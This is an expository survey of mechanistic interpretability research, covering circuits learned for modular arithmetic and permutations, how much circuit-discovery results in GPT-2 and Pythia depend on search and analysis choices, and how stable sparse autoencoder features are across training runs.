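In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained on permutations in the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead, as McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. One such coset is the set of all rearrangements that send item 1 to place 5. A network can identify ab as a member from just one fact about each input, for example that the first rearrangement sends item 1 to place 3 and the second moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5. This narrows 120 possibilities to 24, and similar facts about three more items leave only one.

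The scores alone could not have settled this disagreement. The number of items left in place after applying ab and then undoing c is the number that ab and c send to the same place, so the standard trace equals the number of cosets on which ab and c agree, minus 1. A researcher therefore has to look at the intermediate steps to tell whether the network multiplied matrices or checked cosets. McCracken and colleagues treat Stander's result as a refutation. On that reading, the networks were of the same kind and the earlier account of their internal steps was wrong, although its formula for the scores still fitted well.

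Later in 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross tried to unify the two accounts and tested their explanation by using it to prove bounds on performance. Running an S₅ network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs gives its exact accuracy, but if an explanation captures the network's structure, a program can use it to prove a minimum accuracy with less computation. The proof must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, so an incomplete explanation gives a weak guarantee.

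Their explanation let them prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy in about a third of the time it takes to run every pair. The bound was at least 95% for 45% of the networks they had trained. They could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone, which suggests that both were incomplete. This test is stricter than measuring explained variance, because nothing the network does can be dismissed as noise. For the other 55% of networks, it is unclear whether they work differently or the bound was too loose.

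### One template for every network

McCracken and colleagues propose that all these networks share a more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders when divided by several smaller numbers can determine its remainder when divided by their product. On the 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 leaves remainder 1 when divided by either 3 or 4, and 1 is the only hour that does the same.

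Frequencies can encode these remainders. With k = 4, each hour is a turn of 120°, so 0, 3, 6 and 9 land on the same point and form an exact coset. A unit with this frequency responds to all four equally. With k = 5, no two hours coincide, but 5 and 7 lie 30° either side of 0, so a unit that is active for 0 is active for them too. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. A prime modulus, such as 59 or 113, has only approximate cosets. In their template, a network learns a few frequencies, and the overlap of the approximate cosets identifies the answer.

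They also calculated how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network learns m frequencies at random and adds their cosines. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough. For a modulus ten times as large, six are. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

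This prediction makes the template more than a relabelling, but does not hold for fully connected networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding. These networks learn every available frequency, which means 29 for a modulus of 59. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number of frequencies so much.

This study unified the earlier accounts by describing the networks more abstractly. Under that description, the clock and the pizza could be different implementations of the template, just as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. Seven months later, largely the same team argued that the clock does not occur. The first claim is compatible with Zhong and colleagues being right about the differences, but the second is not. Whether two networks run "the same algorithm" therefore depends partly on how much detail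 the researcher counts as part of the algorithm.

The teams also fitted different quantities. Nanda and colleagues fitted activations after ReLU and found that products of sines and cosines described most units well. McCracken and colleagues fitted the inputs to ReLU and found that simple sums of sines and cosines described most first-layer units well. Applying ReLU to such a sum creates products of sines and cosines, so both descriptions of a unit could be accurate.

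### Multiplication in the wrong coordinates

Unsuitable coordinates can make a simple mechanism look complicated. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that a transformer trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies equally, whereas networks trained on addition use only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this pattern to the method of analysis, because the usual Fourier transform suits addition rather than multiplication.

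The transform also has a version for multiplication, based on powers. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before repeating. Since 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, we can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. When the analyst orders the numbers by exponent, the embedding again uses few frequencies and the units fall into clear groups.

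Here, the descriptions differed even though the task was the same, and repeating the analysis with a different transform exposed the problem. An analyst who is free to change coordinates can also find structure that isn't there, as the results on alignment maps showed. This risk is lower here because the new coordinates come from the arithmetic of multiplication, not from fitting them to the network.

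### The same algorithm in different circuits

Networks can also differ in their weights while sharing an algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues found that which representations networks learned, and in what order, varied between training runs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to the random starting weights. A researcher who listed one network's frequencies would learn little about which ones the next network uses.

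Sager and colleagues showed that the training method affects the size of the circuit. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 256 units to add modulo 31, and varied the rule that turns errors into weight changes. According to their checks, every rule that performed well on new pairs produced the same periodic computation. For most of these rules, the shared formula explained only 42% to 68% of the variance in the scores. But in the two cases they tested most closely, the formula alone classified every new pair correctly, and they found little sign of a second computation shared between runs.

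To measure how many units a circuit uses, they took the size aⱼ of each unit's outgoing weights and calculated

(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

Four units of equal size give an effective size of 4, while sizes of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give 16/10 = 1.6. With a standard training rule, the first hidden layer had an effective size of about 154 units. When the researchers rescaled the training signal to be equally strong for every unit, the effective size rose to 254 and accuracy on new pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

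This measure depends on how the ReLU units are scaled, so Sager and colleagues repeated the comparison with a version that rescaling does not affect. The result still rose from 0.34 to 0.81, where 1 means that all units contribute equally. When they switched rules after a network had learned the task, its circuit spread across nearly the whole layer within 5,000 passes through the data, while accuracy stayed at 99.7%.

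Networks with spread-out circuits kept more of their accuracy when the researchers deleted random units. Those with concentrated circuits learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using previously unused units.

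## Circuits found in pretrained language models

Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit in an XOR network, but nobody can do this for a language model. Even GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, has 32,491 connections between its components, and any subset of them is a possible circuit. Researchers therefore use search procedures that return one circuit at a time. Four studies from 2026 examined how much the circuit found depends on the procedure, and two of them seem to contradict each other.

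### Indirect object identification

Much of this research uses the name-choosing task on which Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task, in which a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small scores the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences.

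GPT-2 small is a transformer with 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads followed by a small feedforward network. The heads work in parallel and copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components read. A researcher can cut the connection between two components and leave everything else in place.

Wang and colleagues explained the behaviour with 26 of the 144 heads. The main groups carry out three steps:

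1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) steer the next group away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

To test this circuit, they ablated all the other heads. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its average output, so they replaced each output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This average keeps information about grammar but not about which name occurs twice. The circuit preserved 87% of the gap between the two names' scores.

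When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name-mover heads, other heads took over and the gap shrank by only 5%. They point out that a model might run two identical circuits in parallel and need only one of them. Either circuit alone would then be perfectly faithful, but neither would be a complete explanation. Their own circuit failed the hardest test of completeness, because a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

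### How a search chooses connections

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit largely by hand. Newer methods automate the work in different ways:

- ACDC works backwards from the output. It replaces the value on one connection with the value from a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names, and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a threshold, it removes the connection for good.
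- Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from gradients and keeps the connections with the largest ones. Suppose a connection carries 2 for the original prompt and 0.5 for the corrupted one, and the score rises by 0.4 for each unit of increase. The estimated effect is (0.5 − 2) × 0.4 = −0.6.
- Edge Pruning and DiscoGP give each connection an adjustable switch. Gradient descent then looks for settings that preserve the behaviour with few switches on.

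Like other searches that remove parts one at a time, ACDC can return a different circuit if the order changes. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 connections appeared in all of them.

### Two circuits that share 4.1% of their connections

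Chen and colleagues then searched for a second circuit for indirect object identification by running DiscoGP again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, which is 4.1% of the 2,351 that appeared in either. Each circuit chose the right name in 100% of the test sentences with every other connection set to zero. On other tests of grammar and code, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

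The penalty was not essential. Twenty searches with it had 11 connections in common, and twenty searches without it, which differed only in their random starting points, had 20 in common.

Chen and colleagues call the 4.1% overlap close to chance, although the two circuits share 96 connections and random circuits of the same sizes would share only about 46. They also argue that both circuits are active in normal operation and that neither is merely a backup. But removing the first circuit from the model lowers accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though the second circuit loses only the 96 shared connections. Either the shared connections matter a great deal, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit once the first is gone.

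A search over so many possible circuits also resembles training, so it could assemble a circuit that gets the right answer in a way the full model does not. A possible example is a circuit they found with just three connections, which is right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first layer's feedforward network and then attention head 10.7 to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that this head normally works against the right answer, because it lowers the score of the name it attends to.

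The three connections supply nothing to the part of the head that selects which tokens to read, so the head should read all tokens equally. It would then lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once. This may be why the head gives the right answer on its own. If so, the small circuit solves the task by counting names. But the three connections also matter in the full model, where removing any one leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowers it to about 31%.

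How much the circuits overlap depends on the criterion they must meet. With Edge Pruning, the minimum overlap between two circuits was 6.4% when they only had to get the task right, and 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. A stricter standard of faithfulness therefore rules out some alternative circuits but leaves many.

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem based on counting. Suppose each connection adds a fixed amount to the gap between the two names' scores. There are 30,045,015 possible circuits made of 10 connections out of 30. If their totals lie between −10 and 10 and differences below 0.01 don't matter, only 2,001 results are distinguishable, so an average of 15,015 circuits share each one. When enough circuits share a result, at least two of them must have few connections in common. If the model also prefers the right name by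 a wide enough margin, the small difference between their totals cannot change the answer.

This calculation is for one prompt. Each additional prompt multiplies the number of distinguishable results by 2,001, so three prompts give about 8 billion, far more than the number of circuits. Real models have many more connections, but tasks also have many more prompts. Counting also shows only that two circuits agree with each other. Both could be wrong, so the proof has to assume that they stay close to the full model. The theorem describes conditions under which several good circuits would exist, but the evidence that they do exist comes from the experiments.

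### Different connections, same function

Low overlap would matter less if the circuits did the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using a copying task in which the model should output D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They drew the tokens from four word-frequency bands and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

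The circuits seemed to depend on word frequency. In the largest model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by 38.5% on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The gap is small but statistically reliable, and a researcher who compared only structure might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

Tests of function, however, suggested that the connections found in only one band's circuit were not specific to that band. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added one band's unique connections to the core that all five conditions shared, accuracy in the largest model rose by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. They also copied activations from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time, almost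 exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

To check that these tests do not always find the same function, the team trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules that should use different mechanisms. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of them direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when the difference is this large.

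Bayat Makou and colleagues call the circuits "interchangeable", which is still slightly too strong. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rarer words. The team attributes this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The study also did not test for differences between token positions or inside a component.

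The study showed how much a circuit's score can depend on how researchers run it. Many studies keep every output of a selected component, including connections that the search rejected. Doing this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points in the largest model.

### Seven analysis choices

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) kept the model and task fixed and varied the analysis. The European Union's AI Act motivated the study because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit is useful evidence only if a second competent analyst would report a compatible one.

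Mahale combined the options for seven analysis choices: the objective of the search, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation score, the size threshold, the prompt variant and the random sample of prompts. All the options came from published software. One of the seven search objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In 52% of these, no circuit met the threshold. A fixed program turned the circuit from each of the remaining 7,561 combinations into a claim about where the behaviour happens (early, middle or late layers) and how many components take part.

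Two combinations led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, with 41.1% of the total, was that many components in early layers are responsible. The next, with 28.5%, was that a few components in late layers are. If we ignore the number of components, 47.9% of the claims name early layers, 43.6% late layers and 8.5% middle layers. The probability that two of these simpler claims differ is

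1 − (0.479² + 0.436² + 0.085²) = 0.573

Fixing the evaluation score reduced overall disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%, while fixing any other single choice reduced it by at most about three percentage points.

Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the figure fell to 27.5%. The two most common claims, which Mahale says contradict each other, may be partial descriptions of one process. According to Wang and colleagues, S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 act on name-mover heads in layers 9 and 10, and both depend on earlier heads. A circuit with ten connections might include only the last steps, while one with thousands would also include the early ones.

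Circuit size also distorts the comparison with random circuits. Across all sizes, random circuits disagreed 67.7% of the time, less often than discovered ones. The rate was lower because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component and so always leads to the same claim. At equal size, random circuits disagreed 42.3% of the time, more often than discovered ones.

Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance, which makes the result more credible, but the study covers only one model and one task. Also, 52% of the surviving circuits come from one of the four evaluation scores, because the threshold rejected most circuits under the other three.

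### Do the two studies conflict?

Mahale anticipated the objection that the circuits might be interchangeable, and checked whether pairs of them were right and wrong on the same sentences. They agreed on 60.3% of sentences. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Circuits with these accuracies would agree on about 59.7% of sentences by chance, so kappa is only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, found agreement of 78% to 93% in their four larger models.

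| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Copying a token | Indirect object identification |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Seven analysis choices |
| Search method | Mainly ACDC | Gradient-based attribution |
| Connections per circuit | About 400 to 3,600 | 10 to 10,000, with a third of circuits at 10 |
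| Evidence about function | Transfer, swaps and raw agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |

The agreement figures are less contradictory than they look. If two circuits are each right 92% of the time and make their errors independently, they are both right on 84.6% of examples and both wrong on 0.6%, so they agree on about 85%. The average accuracy of the circuits in the four larger Pythia models ranged from 88% to 96%, so they would agree on 79% to 92% of examples by chance, almost exactly the range that Bayat Makou and colleagues observed. Kappa might therefore be low in their data too, and their evidence for a shared mechanism has to come from the transfer tests and the swaps.

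A low kappa is also weak evidence of different mechanisms when the circuits barely work. In Mahale's study, accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and 51% is close to chance. The search method may partly explain the low accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a gradient-based method at the same circuit sizes as ACDC, and it recovered only 2% to 15% of the four larger models' accuracy.

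Poor circuits cannot be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size. The better circuits make few errors, and some of these may come from the values that the ablation substitutes, so they would be weak evidence about the mechanism. Running the transfer tests on Mahale's more accurate circuits would help settle this. For now, both main findings could be true. A model may copy rare and common words in the same way, while different analysis choices identify different parts of a mechanism.

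### Many settings or many analysts

Mahale's design comes from psychology, where researchers call it a multiverse analysis, in which one analyst runs every defensible combination of choices. A many-team study instead gives the same data to independent groups. In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported in *Nature* that 70 teams had tested the same nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans. No two teams used the same sequence of steps, and their conclusions varied considerably, even among teams whose intermediate results were strongly correlated.

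The two designs measure different things. Mahale's 73.2% weights every combination that produced a circuit equally, including some that few people would choose. Real teams would probably mostly use default settings and discard circuits that perform no better than guessing, which would reduce disagreement. But they might use methods the software does not offer, or interpret the same circuit differently, which would increase it. The brain-imaging teams had fixed hypotheses to accept or reject, whereas circuit researchers often decide what to claim.

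Independent groups have sometimes disagreed about the same behaviour in a network. Mahale cites Lan and colleagues, who describe two papers with conflicting conclusions and a third that judged both partly correct but not comparable. Several groups have analysed indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, so that research resembles an informal many-team study. Wang and colleagues explained the behaviour with 26 heads, while Chen and colleagues found circuits ranging from three connections to more than a thousand. These groups set different standards of success, so their results don't show how much analysts would disagree under common rules. Measuring that would require a coordinated study that fixed the model, the task and the standard in advance.

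### When two ablations disagree

Mahale's results show that analysis choices matter, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. The interpretability company Goodfire had changed a language model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 units. Yavuz wanted to know how many units such an effect requires, and studied groups of 12 in smaller models. A group of 12 has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

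In the first experiment, the model Qwen3-0.6B chose a country's capital from two options. Yavuz selected 12 units with large effects. Setting them to zero reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units barely changed it. The effect also appeared on rephrased and new questions. This looks like good evidence that the units store knowledge about capitals.

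However, replacing their activations with those from other capital questions made almost no difference. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and differed from their average on other questions by only 0.12. Zeroing the units had removed a nearly constant signal that later layers relied on. For example, if a unit outputs 2.5 for every question and a later unit has a bias of −2.5 to cancel it, zeroing the first unit disrupts the second, even though the first carries no information about the question. Both measurements were correct, but only the replacement tested whether the units carried information specific to one question.

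The second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 units with those from a question that asked only for the main character. Across three models, the response then began with the intermediate answer ("Simba" here) for 26 of 32 questions. Replacing the activations of random units never had this effect. Activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption.

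In the 28 cases where overwriting all 12 selected units reversed the model's preference, the smallest subset that also reversed it had between one and eight units. In 17 of these cases, two subsets with no units in common each reversed the preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had weakly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where its preference was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong preferences after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. The search also covered only the 12 selected units, so it may have missed alternatives that include other units.

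### Proposed remedies

Yavuz recommends that researchers compare an ablation with activations from other inputs and with random units, and report how strongly the model preferred its original answer. These checks take little work, and the first one showed that the result about capitals was misleading.

Another remedy is to repeat the search and keep only the connections that recur. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that 57% to 82% of the connections shared by all five conditions appeared in all three repeats, compared with 1% to 2% of those found in a single condition. Keeping the connections that appeared in most repeats raised accuracy by about five percentage points. But recurrence doesn't guarantee that a connection belongs to the model's main mechanism. The 11 connections that appeared in all twenty searches by Chen and colleagues were over 90% accurate on their own, but they included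 the three-connection circuit that may only count names.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of voting into a mathematical guarantee in *Certified Circuits*. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Create 1,000 random subsets of the prompts by leaving out each prompt with probability p.
2. Run the same search on every subset.
3. Include a connection if the share of searches that select it is reliably above a threshold τ, and reject it if the share that omit it is. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

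With 99.9% confidence, the decisions about included and rejected connections then withstand r additions, removals or replacements of prompts, where r is log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. The procedure leaves each prompt out of 60% of the subsets, so changing one prompt can affect at most 40% of the votes. A connection with 95% of the votes would therefore keep at least 55%, which is still a majority. If its share fell below the 95% threshold, the procedure would abstain.

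On indirect object identification, the certified circuit matched the ordinary search's 100% accuracy with 58% fewer connections. The guarantee covers changes to the prompts but not to the method. In Mahale's study, fixing the prompt variant or the random sample reduced disagreement by less than one percentage point each, while fixing the evaluation score reduced it by 14 points. Certification may therefore not address the larger sources of disagreement. But Mahale measured broad claims, which can stay the same when individual connections change.

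Mahale proposes a rule that does cover the method. Analysts would list every defensible setting, publish the program that turns circuits into claims, and report what share of the settings supports the most common claim. In Mahale's study that share was 41.1%, well below the most lenient standard considered, 80%. The rule doesn't require anyone to decide which setting is correct, but people would still have to agree on which settings to list. An analyst who added many similar settings that favour early layers could raise the share without learning anything new about the model.

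## Features found in pretrained language models

To understand a circuit diagram, researchers need to know what its parts respond to, but the units of a language model are hard to label because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that a model represents, often as directions in the space of activations. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. This method uses sparse coding, which Charles and others used as a theory of what networks do, to analyze a network's activations, and it can only find features that fit its assumptions.

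### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

For an activation vector x, the simplest autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

As in sparse coding, D holds the atoms and z their amounts, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over millions of tokens. Other types limit activity differently. TopK, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest amounts.

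These formulas assume that each feature is a direction, because it contributes a multiple of one atom. They also assume that only a few features are active at once, because the penalty or the limit k requires it, and that there are at most as many features as columns in D, a number the researcher chooses in advance.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how dictionary size and the sparsity penalty affect which features a sparse autoencoder finds. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six atoms can describe every coloured shape with two atoms active at a time, while a dictionary of nine can give each combination its own atom. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, the penalty for a blue square is 2λ with separate atoms. A combined atom of length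 1 has to be multiplied by √2, so its penalty is only 1.41λ. Training a larger dictionary will therefore tend to produce a "blue square" feature, even though the model represents colour and shape separately.

### Changing only the random seed

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, so a simple test is to retrain it with a different random seed and see which features reappear. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 atoms on one feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, about 0.7 at an angle of 45° and 0 for perpendicular directions. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by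 atoms gave it the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the features met this standard. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, 30% did. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of a typical autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature matched with it in the other run (cosine similarity 0.10) responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder would miss some interpretable features and could not tell which ones.

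Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that the problem is less severe if researchers choose their methods well. They tuned seven types of autoencoder on Pythia 160M for consistency between runs, and TopK reached a mean cosine similarity of 0.80. This mean is not directly comparable with the 42% figure. If half of the feature pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the mean would be 0.80, but only half of the features would count as shared. Still, in one comparison of two runs, 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so the improvement seems real. Common features were the most consistent, with the mean cosine rising from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent.

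### Which features come back

To measure how stable individual features are, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms. They then checked how often each feature of one run had a close match in the other 95. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

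The unstable features mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for their lower activity, but this still damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing the stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable features also tended to concern the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the descriptions of stable features.

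The studies disagree about which type of autoencoder is most consistent. Song and colleagues ranked TopK above the standard ReLU, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81% of ReLU features were stable. But at a similar level of activity, the ReLU autoencoder explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Choosing ReLU for its stability may therefore mean a worse reconstruction.

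With more training, the unstable share in GPT-2 fell until it levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens. Some instability may remain because several dictionaries can be equally good. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B represents graded concepts such as temperature, colour and the days of the week along curves. Moving the activations from Wednesday's position towards Thursday's changed the model's output smoothly, so the curves affect behaviour.

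A circle illustrates why this leads to disagreement between runs. Three atoms at 120° to each other can reconstruct any point on the circle with non-negative amounts, and the same three atoms rotated by 60° can do so too. If the data points are spread evenly, both dictionaries reconstruct them perfectly with the same average penalty. Yet each atom has a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart, so the two dictionaries share no features by the usual standard.

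Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where the unstable atoms differed from run to run but together covered much the same region of activation space. They also built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, while the features in the plane had about a 25% chance of recurring. These results make the explanation plausible, but they don't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

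Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder's features will recur in another autoencoder. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on different amounts of data and compared them with reference versions trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were already close to those of the reference. But in one set of tests on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million.

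Ghosh and colleagues also proved that features converge as the amount of data grows, if training finds the best dictionary and that dictionary is unique apart from the order of its atoms. The circle violates the uniqueness condition. Choosing unusually varied activations, rather than sampling them at random, gave more interpretable features in 79% of comparisons but generally worse reconstructions.

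### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues studied the effect of dictionary size by training eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 atoms. They inserted single features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Features without a close counterpart usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. For instance, the dictionary with 1,536 atoms had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing similar.

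Adding features that did have a close counterpart usually made the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then counted the same information twice. These features worked only when they replaced their counterparts. Sometimes two specific features replaced one general feature, which researchers call feature splitting. In other cases, a feature in the larger dictionary resembled several in the smaller one, as in the blue square example.

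Leask and colleagues next tested whether the features of a large dictionary could be split into smaller parts. They trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 atoms of one dictionary to rebuild each atom from about four of 2,304 "meta" atoms. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, space and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

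This is good evidence that many features have meaningful parts, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 builds "Einstein" from them. The second autoencoder also assumes that everything is a sparse sum of directions, and its reconstructions explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible features, and recommend choosing a size that suits the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) adds that feature splitting is a problem only for researchers who expect a network to have one true decomposition.

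### Different types detect different concepts

An autoencoder's activation function also limits which concepts a single feature can isolate. Suppose three concepts lie at 1, 2 and 3 along a line. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a threshold, so it can isolate the concept at 1 or the one at 3, but never the one at 2. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out the corresponding assumption for each type:

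| Type | How it limits activity | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A penalty on the total amount | Those that one flat boundary separates from the rest |
| JumpReLU | A learned threshold for each feature | The same |
| TopK | Only the k largest amounts remain | Those that differ in direction and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE, their own design | Features compete by their distance from the input | Those that lie some distance apart |

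They tested the table on artificial two-dimensional clusters, scoring each feature by F1, which penalizes both missed examples and false alarms. A feature scores 0.5 if it is active for every example of a concept and for twice as many other examples. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. SpaDE features scored 1 on both clusters.

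Another test used clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, so no small k worked for all the clusters.

SpaDE's success is unsurprising, since Hindupur and colleagues designed it for the two properties they were testing. The failures of the other types of sparse autoencoder are more informative because they result from the activation functions, so more training would not remove them. The remaining experiments, on a pretrained vision model and a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, found related differences between types. They do not show how many concepts each type misses in a large language model.

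### Random networks and random dictionaries

Autoencoders produce too many features for people to check by hand, so researchers often automate the work. A language model writes a description of a feature from passages where the feature is active, and a model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other text. The feature gets a high interpretability score if the predictions are accurate.

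*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to versions with random weights. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores were near chance in a control that replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

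A random network can have interpretable features because text has structure. If every occurrence of "lion" enters the network as the same vector, random layers will still produce related activations for it, and an autoencoder can find a "lion" feature even though the network is untrained. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. They claim that average interpretability scores fail to show what training adds, not that autoencoders miss it.

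At least in GPT-2, stability across seeds distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis on an untrained copy, the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, even though descriptions of the features could still score highly.

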